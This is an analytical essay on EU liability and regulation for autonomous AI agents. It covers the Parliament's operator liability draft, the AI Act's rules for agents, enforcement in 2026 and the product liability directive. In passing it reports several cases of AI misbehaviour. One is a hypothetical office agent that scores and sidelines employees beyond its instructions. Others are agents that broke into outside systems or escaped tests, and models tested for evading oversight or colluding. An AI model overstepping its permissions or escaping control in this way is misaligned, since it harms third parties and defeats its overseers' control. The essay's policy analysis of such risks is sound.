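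In paragraph 7, the Parliament wrote that harm from AI systems is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering" with them, and noted in this respect that it is not necessary to give them legal personality. It conceded that the systems' opacity, connectivity and autonomy could make it "very difficult or even impossible" in practice to trace a harmful action to a specific human input or design decision. To address this, it would hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk.

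The concession is consistent with the opening claim. If a hospital installs a scheduling agent that misreads a letter and delays a scan, the hospital is a cause of the delay, because the agent could not have caused it without being installed. This holds even if nobody can tell which line of code, training example or setting led to the misreading. Some lawyers had been more optimistic about tracing. According to RENFORCE Blog, Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning suggested at the Utrecht seminar in 2018 that human involvement could still be traced. By 2020 the Parliament was no longer relying on such tracing.

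However, the opening claim is a weak reason to refuse AI legal personality. People's actions also cause nearly all the harm companies do, yet the law treats companies as persons. The argument about control is better because victims can sue whoever controls the AI, and giving them someone to sue was the main purpose of electronic personhood.

The Parliament did not formally withdraw its earlier request. Its 2020 resolution lists the 2017 resolution among the texts taken into account. In 2020 the Parliament called legal personality unnecessary, but it did not call it wrong or ask for a ban.

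### Frontend and backend operators

The draft regulation makes operators liable and defines two kinds. A frontend operator has some control over the risk of running the system and benefits from running it. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support, which also gives it some control over the risk. The Parliament compared an operator to a car owner, but recognised that the backend operator may have more control than the firm that appears to be in charge.

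In the case of the delivery robot that drives through a shop window, the firm that runs the delivery service is the frontend operator, and the firm that keeps updating the software and supplies the map data is the backend operator. Under paragraph 13, operators are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can claim the whole loss from any one of them. If the damage is €300,000, the shopkeeper can collect all of it from the delivery firm. If the software firm had two-thirds of the control, the delivery firm can then recover €200,000 from it. If the software firm has gone bankrupt, the delivery firm bears the €200,000 loss and the shopkeeper keeps the full compensation.

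This provides much of what supporters of electronic personhood hoped to gain from having a single defendant, but the draft's definition of an operator awkwardly excludes any backend operator whose liability the product liability directive already covers. If the software firm counted as a producer, the shopkeeper would have to prove a defect to claim from it, and only the delivery firm would face the new rules.

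An AI agent on a server fits these definitions reasonably well. The draft covers "virtual" as well as physical activities, so the machine does not need a body. A shop owner who uses an agent to buy packaging would probably be its frontend operator, and the company that hosts and updates the agent a backend operator. But the draft covers only injury, property damage, and significant "immaterial" harm (an impairment of someone's personal interests) that leads to a verifiable economic loss. A supplier whose only harm was losing money on an order the agent placed and then abandoned would probably not be covered.

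### Strict liability for some systems

The operator of a high-risk system would be strictly liable, even if it had been careful or the system had acted autonomously. It would owe nothing if the harm was caused by *force majeure*, an extraordinary event beyond its control, or if the victim was mainly responsible, and it would owe less if the victim had contributed to the harm. It would also have to carry insurance. A system would count as high-risk only if it appeared on an official list, which the Commission would review at least every six months. The operator of an unassessed system that caused repeated serious incidents would also be strictly liable.

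The Parliament had public places in mind. Its draft contrasts people in a square or a neighbouring house, whom nobody can identify in advance, with hospital patients having surgery or customers at a demonstration in a small shop, who have usually agreed to the use of the system. The distinction sensibly protects bystanders, but consenting to surgery does not help a patient find out why a robot failed.

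The draft also capped strict liability. An operator would pay at most €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or immaterial harm, and several victims of the same operation would have to share those sums. If a driverless bus on the list crashed and injured ten passengers, each with losses of €1 million, they could recover €2 million in total under the regulation, or €200,000 each. In 2017 the Parliament had insisted that the law must not restrict compensation for injuries because a non-human agent caused them. The 2020 draft made victims' claims easier to prove, but its caps might have left seriously injured people with less than that principle required.

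Even without electronic persons, a cap of this kind creates some of the moral hazard that opponents saw in them. The robot in the earlier example has a 1% yearly chance of destroying property worth €2 million. Capping liability at €1 million cuts the owner's expected loss from €20,000 a year to €10,000. The owner would still buy a precaution costing €5,000, but not one costing €15,000, even though society would gain from it. The problem is much milder than with a robot that holds only €100,000.

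The Parliament kept compulsory insurance and limited liability from its 2017 list. It rejected a publicly financed EU compensation fund, although the draft encouraged member states to set up temporary funds in exceptional cases.

### Fault liability for the rest

Every other system, in practice most software, would have stayed under fault liability. The law would presume that the operator was at fault, so the victim would not have to prove carelessness. The operator could rebut the presumption by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the updates, but not merely by blaming the system's autonomy.

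The hospital with the scheduling agent did all of those things. Assuming the agent was not on the high-risk list, the hospital would not have to pay the patient who lost the use of a leg, even though a human clerk would have recognised the urgent letter. The draft's defence depends entirely on how the hospital behaved. The draft has no equivalent of the liability experts' delegate rule, which would have compared the agent's performance with that of a human helper.

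The result is odd given the draft's rule on hackers, which makes the operator pay if a system is interfered with by a third party who cannot be traced or has no money. On a literal reading, the careful hospital would have to compensate the patient if an anonymous hacker had altered the scheduler, but not if the scheduler had made the same mistake by itself. The Parliament therefore accepted that an innocent operator should sometimes bear a victim's loss, but did not extend this to ordinary errors by an autonomous system.

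### Tool, product and attribution

Three claims about AI are easy to confuse: that it is a tool, that it is a product, and that a person or company must always be responsible for it. They lead to different results in the hospital case, and the EU texts support some more strongly than others.

| Claim | What it means for the scheduling agent | Strongest support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
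| AI is a tool | The booking is simply the hospital's own act | The 2020 draft's preamble, and its defence for careful operators | The Parliament's 2017 statement that autonomous robots are less like "simple tools" |
| AI is a product | The manufacturer pays if a defect in the agent caused the harm | Moedas's speech in 2017, and the Commission's 2018 plan for guidance on product liability | In 2020 the Parliament still wanted to know whether digital content and services counted as products |
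| A person or company must always answer for AI | The patient has a human or corporate defendant | The High-Level Expert Group's rejection of legal personality, and the Parliament's paragraph 7 | A careful operator of an ordinary system would owe nothing |

None of these claims implies the others. A company that writes an agent for its own use has a tool, but it has not sold a product. A guard dog is property and its keeper may be strictly liable for a bite, but few people would describe the bite as simply an act of the keeper. In 2020 the Parliament itself mentioned animals as an example of a risk that the responsible person cannot control. Under the delegate position, too, only people and companies pay, but the machine is not merely a tool.

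The Commission's early statements mostly support the product claim. When Moedas listed machinery and product safety rules, he was treating robots as goods that somebody makes and sells. The 2018 strategy continued in that direction by promising guidance, although its autonomy-based definition does not suggest that a system's acts are simply its user's acts. In 2020 the Parliament wanted product liability to keep applying to producers of defective AI systems, but only "when the AI-system qualifies as a product". It asked the Commission to clarify the definition of a product and to consider widening "producer" to include programmers and service providers.

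The third claim has the broadest support if it means that liability may fall only on people and companies, never on the machine. The texts after 2017 all support that reading. The Parliament had already written in 2017 that responsibility should lie with a human "at least at the present stage", and the liability experts and the High-Level Expert Group then moved towards the same result for different reasons. But the 2020 draft does not support the claim if it means that somebody will always have to compensate the victim. Its preamble states that whoever creates, maintains, controls or interferes with an AI system should be accountable for the harm, yet its articles excuse the careful hospital, so the victim may go uncompensated.

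### Whether "tool framing" is a fair description

The 2020 draft gives good support for this description. In its preamble, the Parliament wanted any change in the law to start by making clear that an AI system is not a legal person, has no human conscience and exists only "to serve humanity". It added that many AI systems are not very different from other technologies. For most systems, liability would depend on how the operator had chosen, monitored and maintained the system, much as it might for a lift or an X-ray machine. Operators could not escape liability by arguing that the machine had acted on its own.

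Even the draft's language of delegation can be read as treating AI as a tool. The draft describes automated decision-making as a user delegating a decision "to an entity" by means of software or a service. In the next sentence, that entity uses automated models to act on the user's behalf, so it is more naturally the company that supplies the service, with the AI as its instrument, than the AI itself.

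However, the Parliament asked for special rules because AI does not behave like an ordinary tool. It defined an autonomous system as one that uses predetermined instructions "without being limited to such instructions". Someone who uses a hammer carefully is not normally strictly liable for an unforeseeable accident, but the operator of a high-risk AI system would have been. The draft also extended liability beyond the user to a backend operator, and it made a user who was not an operator liable only for gross negligence or intent. The tool framing does not explain these choices, which make much more sense as a way of assigning liability to whoever controls the risk.

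"Tool framing" is therefore a fair label for the draft's treatment of ordinary software but a poor one for its treatment of high-risk systems. It also overstates what Europe as a whole had decided by 2020. The institutions had broadly agreed that the machine itself would not be liable, but the Commission had yet to choose between the Parliament's operator rules, the experts' comparison with human helpers and a wider product liability law. Rejecting electronic personhood did not prevent the Commission from making a hospital liable for an automated scheduler's mistakes, as it would be for a clerk's.

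## Whether the AI Act reaches autonomous agents

The AI Act, the EU's first major AI law, deals with preventing harm and leaves compensation to other laws. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Like the EU's product safety rules, it gives firms duties they must meet before any harm occurs. Those duties depend on who supplies a system and what it is for, and both can become unclear when an AI agent chooses its own steps.

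### How the Act allocates duties

Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. These outputs may influence "physical or virtual environments", so the definition covers software without a body. However autonomous a system is, it has no duties of its own. The Act divides them among three roles:

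- The provider of a general-purpose model develops a model that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as a large language model.
- The provider of a system develops an AI system, often on top of another company's model, and supplies it under its own name.
- The deployer uses a system under its own authority.

One company can have several roles. A bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both the provider and the deployer of that agent.

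The duties of providers and deployers depend on a system's risk class. The Act bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product of certain kinds or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for a listed use in one of eight areas, which include employment, education and the administration of justice. A high-risk system must be suitably accurate and robust, log events automatically and allow people to oversee it. Its provider must also manage its risks continuously and register it in an EU database. For most other systems, providers and deployers have only light duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI.

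The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model. If a model's advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how to do this. Providers that follow it must always examine four dangers: cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of human control; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

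Autonomy is treated differently in the AI Act's rules for models and for systems. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating it as a systemic risk. A system's risk class depends on its purpose. A program that ranks job applicants would be high-risk even if a manager had to approve the results. An agent that books meeting rooms could run unsupervised without becoming high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect the classification.

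The Parliament and the national governments amended the Act in June 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards were late. The table lists the dates from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

| Rules | Who must comply | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2026 |
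| Transparency towards users and the public | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Model providers | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, the Act therefore does not yet require anyone to keep logs for an AI agent or assign a person to oversee it, even if the agent is high-risk.

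### Who provides the office agent

Suppose a software company builds a general office agent on another developer's language model and sells it to an accountancy firm. The agent reads the staff's mail, writes code, and hires other companies' agents for jobs such as translation.

At first the roles are clear. The software company is the provider of the system, the accountancy firm is the deployer, and the developer of the language model is the model's provider. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reaches the same general result for agents built on general-purpose models. This part of its analysis builds on *Ahead of the Curve*, a June 2025 report on agents under the Act by The Future Society, the AI governance non-profit where Gardhouse and Oueslati work.

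The roles become less clear when the agent hires other agents. Each hired agent has its own provider, whom the accountancy firm may never have heard of. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission would treat several AI systems as one for classification if each one's output influences decisions. This sensibly stops a company from splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. But the office agent might assemble a combination in the morning and drop it by noon, and nobody would have placed that combination on the market. The software company would be the most obvious candidate for provider, because its product chose the other agents, but it could not have tested the combination in advance.

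Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* distinguishes agents that one provider coordinates within its own product from agents that interact across organisations, and focuses on the second group. The office agent belongs to both groups, because it might divide a coding job among several copies of itself and then send a contract to an outside translation agent. The software company can test and control the copies but not the translation agent.

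Some suppliers have no role under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the tools an agent uses often come from companies that provide neither a model nor an AI system. For high-risk systems, the Act relies mainly on contracts to make these suppliers share information. The accountancy firm's agent might pick a tool within seconds, so any contract would probably consist of standard terms that nobody at the firm had read.

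### Whether it is high-risk

The office agent's risk class depends largely on what the software company writes about it. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. The exclusion would not count if those materials also show that a high-risk use is feasible and foreseeable. If the software company's instructions explain how to shortlist job applicants, a disclaimer in its terms of service would not exempt the agent from the high-risk rules.

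The company probably can if it excludes such uses consistently. WSGR Data Advisor reports that foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of a system's intended purpose, and advises providers to avoid language that promotes high-risk uses. This advice is sound, but it shows a weakness in the rule, because changing the marketing does not change the agent's ability to rank job applicants.

Systems with a clearer purpose are also hard to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The study dates from March 2023, before lawmakers had settled the final text, so the share may be lower now. But Gardhouse and colleagues also give newer examples, such as a legal agent that analyses leases. It might become high-risk if somebody uses it during a lawsuit, because it would then be doing something close to evaluating evidence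 for a court.

### Who oversees it

Suppose the duties have taken effect and the software company accepts that its agent is high-risk. Article 14 then requires the company to design the agent so that people can monitor it, understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. The accountancy firm must follow the company's instructions, suspend use if a serious risk appears, and appoint competent people to oversee the agent.

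Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap between these two sets of duties. The software company must build oversight measures into the agent or specify measures for its customers to take, but the Act does not clearly require the customers to take them. They may overstate the problem, since a court could decide that the duty to follow instructions includes the instructions on oversight.

Finding enough people to watch the agent is harder. If it takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs one minute to check each, the accountancy firm needs ten people watching full time, and might as well have them do the work instead. A stop button helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, and stopping the agent doesn't recall an email it has already sent.

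But the Act does not require anyone to check every action. It calls for oversight that is "appropriate and proportionate", and the software company could meet this by having the agent ask for approval before it pays anyone, deletes files or writes to a client. If only 20 of the agent's 600 hourly actions need approval, one person can check them in 20 minutes. This works well when the company knows in advance which actions are dangerous, but less well when harm builds up through many small steps, such as harmless-looking code changes that together open a security hole.

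The logs have a similar limit. The office agent's log would record that it sent a document to a translation agent and what came back, but not what the translation agent did with the document, which may have included sending part of it to another agent.

### When it takes on a task nobody foresaw

Suppose the software company has excluded high-risk uses in all its materials. A manager at the accountancy firm tells the agent to find out why one team's projects are always late and to fix the problem. The agent reads the team's email, scores each employee on speed and reliability, and moves work away from the three with the lowest scores. The Act lists evaluating workers and assigning tasks based on their behaviour among its high-risk uses, but neither the manager nor the software company asked the agent to do either.

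The closest rule is Article 25, under which a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. This fits a firm that deliberately turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool, but in the example no person decided to change the purpose. A regulator could argue that the accountancy firm changed it by giving such a broad instruction, which would attribute the agent's choice to the firm. That reading is reasonable and close to the delegate position, but the Act does not expressly state it.

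Even on that reading, the duties would come too late, because a provider has to assess a high-risk system before anyone uses it. The accountancy firm would become the provider only after the agent had scored the employees.

The firm would also get little help from the software company. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must normally give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The wording that keeps the software company out of the high-risk class would therefore probably exempt it from this duty. The accountancy firm would then have to show that a system it did not build and cannot inspect meets the Act's requirements.

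### Virkkunen's position and the critics

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Reuters on 9 October 2026 that the EU's rules can deal with rogue AI systems, as Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026) reported. She rejected complaints from technology companies that the Act was already out of date, because lawmakers had provided for new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring. At a summit in Dublin the following week, she repeatedly said that the Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

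The Commission had already taken this view in its written guidance, which states that the Act's definitions of a system and a model "are sufficient to cover AI agents", though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, as summarised by Smith in a piece of the same name, makes a fuller case. It argues that the Act deliberately does not define an agent because it regulates AI systems whatever their design, and that an agent meets every part of the definition of a system.

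MLex's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reported doubts about whether every agent qualifies as an AI system. The office agent clearly does, since it infers what to do next from emails and instructions, and its actions affect a virtual environment. Borderline cases may exist, but they are a minor problem compared with deciding what the Act requires of the agents it covers.

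The evidence supports Virkkunen for one kind of danger. In April she said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). The rules for the most advanced models address agents directly and do not depend on a fixed purpose. Under the code of practice, a developer must test how its model behaves when it can use tools and take a series of actions, and must consider whether it could evade human oversight or collude with other AI systems. If tests show an unacceptable risk, the developer must hold the model back or restrict it.

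The code has less detail on how to control an agent once people are using it. Gardhouse and colleagues found almost nothing in it on oversight procedures or emergency stops. The code lists safeguards for interacting agents but requires none of them. Gardhouse and Oueslati, in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, add that the code mentions risks that arise only when agents interact, but does not specify how to reduce them or whether model providers are responsible.

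The model rules also do not cover ordinary failures, which can cost one business money without threatening society. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who pressed for them. A later version at the Wall Street Journal lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Running a vending machine is not a listed high-risk use, and losing money on one is not a systemic risk, so the Act's main safety duties would not apply to these failures. The same would be true if an office agent ordered €50,000 of unwanted software.

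Even where the high-risk rules apply, they can be hard to adapt to agents. Accuracy is easy to measure if a system reads X-rays, but there may be no single right answer for an agent that decides which client to answer first. Technical standards are supposed to help providers meet the requirements, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that the standard on accuracy will set out methods and metrics without a minimum level of accuracy. Smith, on the other side of the argument, accepts that the draft standards only partly address human oversight, changes in an agent's behaviour while it runs, and transparency when several parties' agents act in a chain.

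Supporters and critics thus agree on more than the headlines suggest. The Act covers the office agent and gives regulators real powers over the model inside it, but does much less to control what the agent may do in a particular office. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to look at an agent's tools and permissions, which seem a better guide to danger than its stated purpose. An agent that can only read mail is much safer than the same agent with a company credit card.

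Recent laws in California and New York impose duties on large developers whatever their models are for. This avoids having to classify each use, but a small company could build a very capable agent without being covered by either law.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. On 2 August 2026, its AI Office gained the power to investigate model providers, order corrections and impose fines. It can also demand access to models and restrict or recall them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Reuters reported 7%, which is the Act's limit for banned practices.

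According to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026), the Commission first used these powers in late August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. It asked how they secure their models, let outsiders test them and monitor how people use them. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen told Reuters on 9 October that she was still assessing the companies' responses to the earlier requests.

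These powers would only partly cover the office agent. The AI Office supervises the agent's language model, but national authorities supervise the agent itself because a separate software company built it. If the same company had made both, the AI Office would supervise both. An agent that hires three others could involve several regulators, each with access to part of the evidence. Providers must report serious incidents only when they can establish a causal link to their own system or model, and Gardhouse and colleagues expect this to be difficult when several components together cause the harm.

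Staffing is another constraint. In July the AI Office had 145 employees, but only 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, a Commission official told Soares. The Commission has asked for 38 more. Gardhouse and colleagues compare this with METR, a non-profit whose roughly 30 employees study little besides the dangers of advanced AI agents. They also found that the AI Office pays senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the British government's AI Security Institute. The office can probably examine a few leading developers closely, but it could not check thousands of business agents, which is one reason the Act leaves most of them to their providers and national authorities.

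### Testing before release and internal use

The Act is least clear about agents that cause trouble before they go on sale. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties for advanced models apply across the "entire lifecycle", from the start of the main training run until the developer retires the model. The Act gives this reading some support, because a developer must notify the AI Office when it expects a model still in training to reach the systemic-risk threshold. This duty would make little sense if the Act applied only from release.

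But Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service. Constantin reports that lawyers say this exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that lawyers have no clear consensus. He sees the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market, and thinks an unreleased model that reaches real systems does not fit that design well.

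The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses this phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so it probably does not include an agent's unplanned escape from a test into another company's computers. A court could sensibly decide that the exemption ends once a test affects outsiders, but the text does not clearly require it.

The Commission has already acted on its broader reading. According to Soares, it admitted that OpenAI had failed to file a report required by the Act after OpenAI's models escaped a test in May. If the exemption covered everything that happens in testing, OpenAI would not have had to report the incident.

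Even if the Commission is right, some of its powers, such as recalling a model, are of little use before the model is released. Orders to reduce a risk would be more useful. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators could clarify which measures they might require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problem.

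It is also unclear how the Act treats some models that a company uses only internally. According to its preamble, the model duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. If a developer kept its most capable model for itself and used it to write the code for its commercial products, it could call this an internal process. The Commission could reply that the code is essential to the products, and the preamble does not settle the question.

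The system rules are stricter here because a company that builds a system for its own use counts as its provider. If the accountancy firm built its own agent to evaluate staff, it would have to meet all the duties for high-risk systems from December 2027. The developer's coding agent would also be a system, but writing software is not on the list of high-risk uses. A fairly weak agent in an accountancy firm could therefore face stricter rules than the most capable agent in a leading AI laboratory. Jahangir reports that scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use.

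## Who pays when an agent causes harm

The AI Office can fine a developer for breaking the AI Act, but the fine does not compensate people harmed by the developer's agent. Victims have to sue for compensation under the EU's product liability rules or under a member state's rules on contracts or fault. The EU recently rewrote its product liability rules to cover software. In 2022 the Commission proposed making fault claims easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

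### Software as a product

The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) replaces the 1985 directive. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, the new directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after that date, while the old rules continue to govern older products.

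Existing AI agents therefore remain under the old rules for now, but perhaps not for long. If an update or continuous learning changes a product substantially, the new directive treats the result as a new product. Unless product safety law sets a different test, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also increases the danger or changes the nature of the danger. Connecting an agent to a much more capable language model could well meet that test.

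The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, which settles a question the Parliament raised in 2020. The main exception is free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A hobbyist who publishes a free, open-source agent is not liable if it causes harm, but a company that builds the hobbyist's code into a product it sells is liable for defects in that code.

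A victim can sue the manufacturer, which includes a company that sells someone else's agent under its own name. If a defective component made the product defective, the victim can also sue the component's manufacturer and claim the whole loss from either. The developer of a language model could therefore be liable alongside the company that built an agent on it. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, a firm that handles warehousing and dispatch. A distributor is liable only if it fails to name, within a month, either a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier. These rules work well for physical goods, but someone who downloads an agent directly from a company in California may find that there is no importer to sue.

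Liability is harder to assign when an agent hires another agent. A manufacturer is liable for another company's component if it authorised or consented to the connection, but making the connection technically possible does not count as consent. If an office agent picks an outside translation agent on its own, the office agent's manufacturer could argue that it had only made the connection possible. The victim could reply that the manufacturer designed the agent to make such choices. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court will have to decide.

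Only natural persons can claim, and only for these kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work.

Compensation covers the financial consequences of such damage, such as the income an injured person loses. Pure economic loss does not qualify, and neither does a breach of privacy or discrimination by itself. If a delivery robot drives through a shop window, the shopkeeper cannot claim under the directive, because the window belongs to a business. A consumer whose agent spends €2,000 on the wrong flights cannot claim either, because the loss is purely economic. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with a warning from the American bank JPMorgan Chase in October that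 customers would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details.

These limits made more sense when the typical defective product was a machine. They exclude most of the harm that AI agents are likely to do, although the directive is still useful when an agent injures someone or deletes private files.

### Proof and defences

As under the 1985 directive, the claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. The court must consider how people can be expected to use the product, how other products may affect it, and any ability it has to keep learning. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should still pay for the harm that behaviour causes. Where manufacturers are concerned, the new directive largely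 removes the Parliament's 2017 worry that nobody would be responsible for what a robot taught itself.

Five presumptions make the claimant's task easier, although the defendant can rebut each of them:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence that it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
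| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

To obtain evidence, the claimant needs only enough facts to make the claim plausible. The final presumption could matter most for AI, because the claimant can persuade the court that proof is too difficult without explaining how the system works. The presumption about safety rules will be less useful for now. A missing log can trigger it, but only where the law requires a log, and the AI Act's logging duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Postponing the Act's high-risk duties therefore also leaves victims with less help in court.

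The hospital patient who lost the use of a leg has a better claim under these rules than under any of the earlier EU proposals. The patient can sue the company that sold the scheduling agent, even though nobody was careless, and can ask the court to order it to disclose the agent's error rate. Proving a defect is the difficult part. If the agent delays fewer urgent referrals than human clerks do, the company will say that the public cannot expect perfection. The directive expressly rules out finding a defect merely because a rival product delays even fewer. A court would have to decide whether missing a letter that any clerk would have understood is a defect in itself.

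A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service, that complying with the law made the product defective, or that the defect probably arose after release. The last defence would have been very useful to makers of learning systems, but it is not available if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, which most companies that sell agents can do at any time.

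The development risk defence gives manufacturers more scope to avoid liability. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect could not have been discovered using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available up to the time the product left its control. A company might argue that no test could have predicted a particular mistake by a language model. The victim would reply that such models are widely known to make unpredictable mistakes, and that the defect is the missing safeguard. The victim's argument seems stronger, particularly given the preamble's treatment of unexpected behaviour, but the directive does not define how specific the undiscoverable defect has to be. Member states may exclude the defence for particular types of product.

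Some of the directive's other rules are stricter than those in the Parliament's 2020 draft. Manufacturers cannot limit their liability to the victim by contract, and national laws cannot cap it. If a hacker exploits a weakness that makes the product defective, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount. But the directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. If a small agent company goes bankrupt, its victims may receive nothing unless their country has a compensation scheme, which the directive allows but does not require.

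### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

The Commission had meant a second directive to help with claims that product liability leaves out. In the *AI Liability Directive* (2022), it wrote that national rules based on fault were "not suited" to claims for damage caused by AI, because complex and opaque systems can make it too hard or expensive to identify the liable person and prove the case. In a 2020 survey, 43% of firms that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle.

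The proposal covered claims by companies as well as individuals, for any damage that national law compensates. It had two main tools. A court could order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If the defendant refused, the court would presume that the defendant had breached its duty of care. The court could also presume part of the causal link.

Suppose a credit agency uses an AI agent to write reports on businesses and skips a human check that the law requires. The agent wrongly reports that a bakery is insolvent, a supplier cancels its deliveries, and the bakery loses €40,000. The bakery has no contract with the agency. Under the proposal, the bakery would have to prove that the agency skipped the check and that the false report caused the loss. If the missing check had likely influenced the report, the court would presume that it had, and the agency would have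 to show otherwise. The bakery could still recover its loss only if national law compensates pure economic loss.

Even with the presumption, claimants still had to prove the defendant's fault, as the European Parliament noted in its summary of the proposal. The exception was when a refusal to disclose evidence allowed the court to presume fault. The hospital in the scheduling case had done everything right, so the patient would have lost a claim against it with or without the new directive.

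The Parliament asked in 2020 for strict liability for operators, but neither directive adopted it. The 2024 directive makes manufacturers strictly liable, which covers a company that builds an agent for its own use but not one that merely runs another company's agent. The Commission considered strict liability and compulsory insurance for AI uses with a particular risk profile, but left the question to a later review. Most businesses that answered its consultation thought strict liability disproportionate, while consumer organisations, citizens and academic institutions strongly supported it.

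Neither text included the liability experts' 2019 delegate rule. The Commission's proposal left the definition of fault to national law, so a court would still have asked whether a person or company had been careless, rather than whether the machine had performed worse than a human helper. National rules on vicarious liability continue to apply, and a judge could extend them to machines, but no EU law requires this.

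The proposed AI Liability Directive never got far. The Parliament's internal market committee, which had doubted in 2017 that much needed changing, called it premature and unnecessary and wanted the legal affairs committee to reject it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Its prospects seemed to improve on 21 January 2025, when Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal in Parliament, set out a timetable for adopting it by February 2026. Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) records that a six-week consultation began on 3 February 2025. The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal on 11 February, while the consultation was still open.

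In the annex to its work programme, the Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason for withdrawing the AI Liability Directive and said it would consider another proposal or a different approach, as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave the Parliament a fuller explanation in October 2026, saying that the Commission had supported the directive but national governments were very reluctant, according to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Both explanations concern a lack of votes, and the Commission did not say in the annex that it had been wrong about fault rules in 2022.

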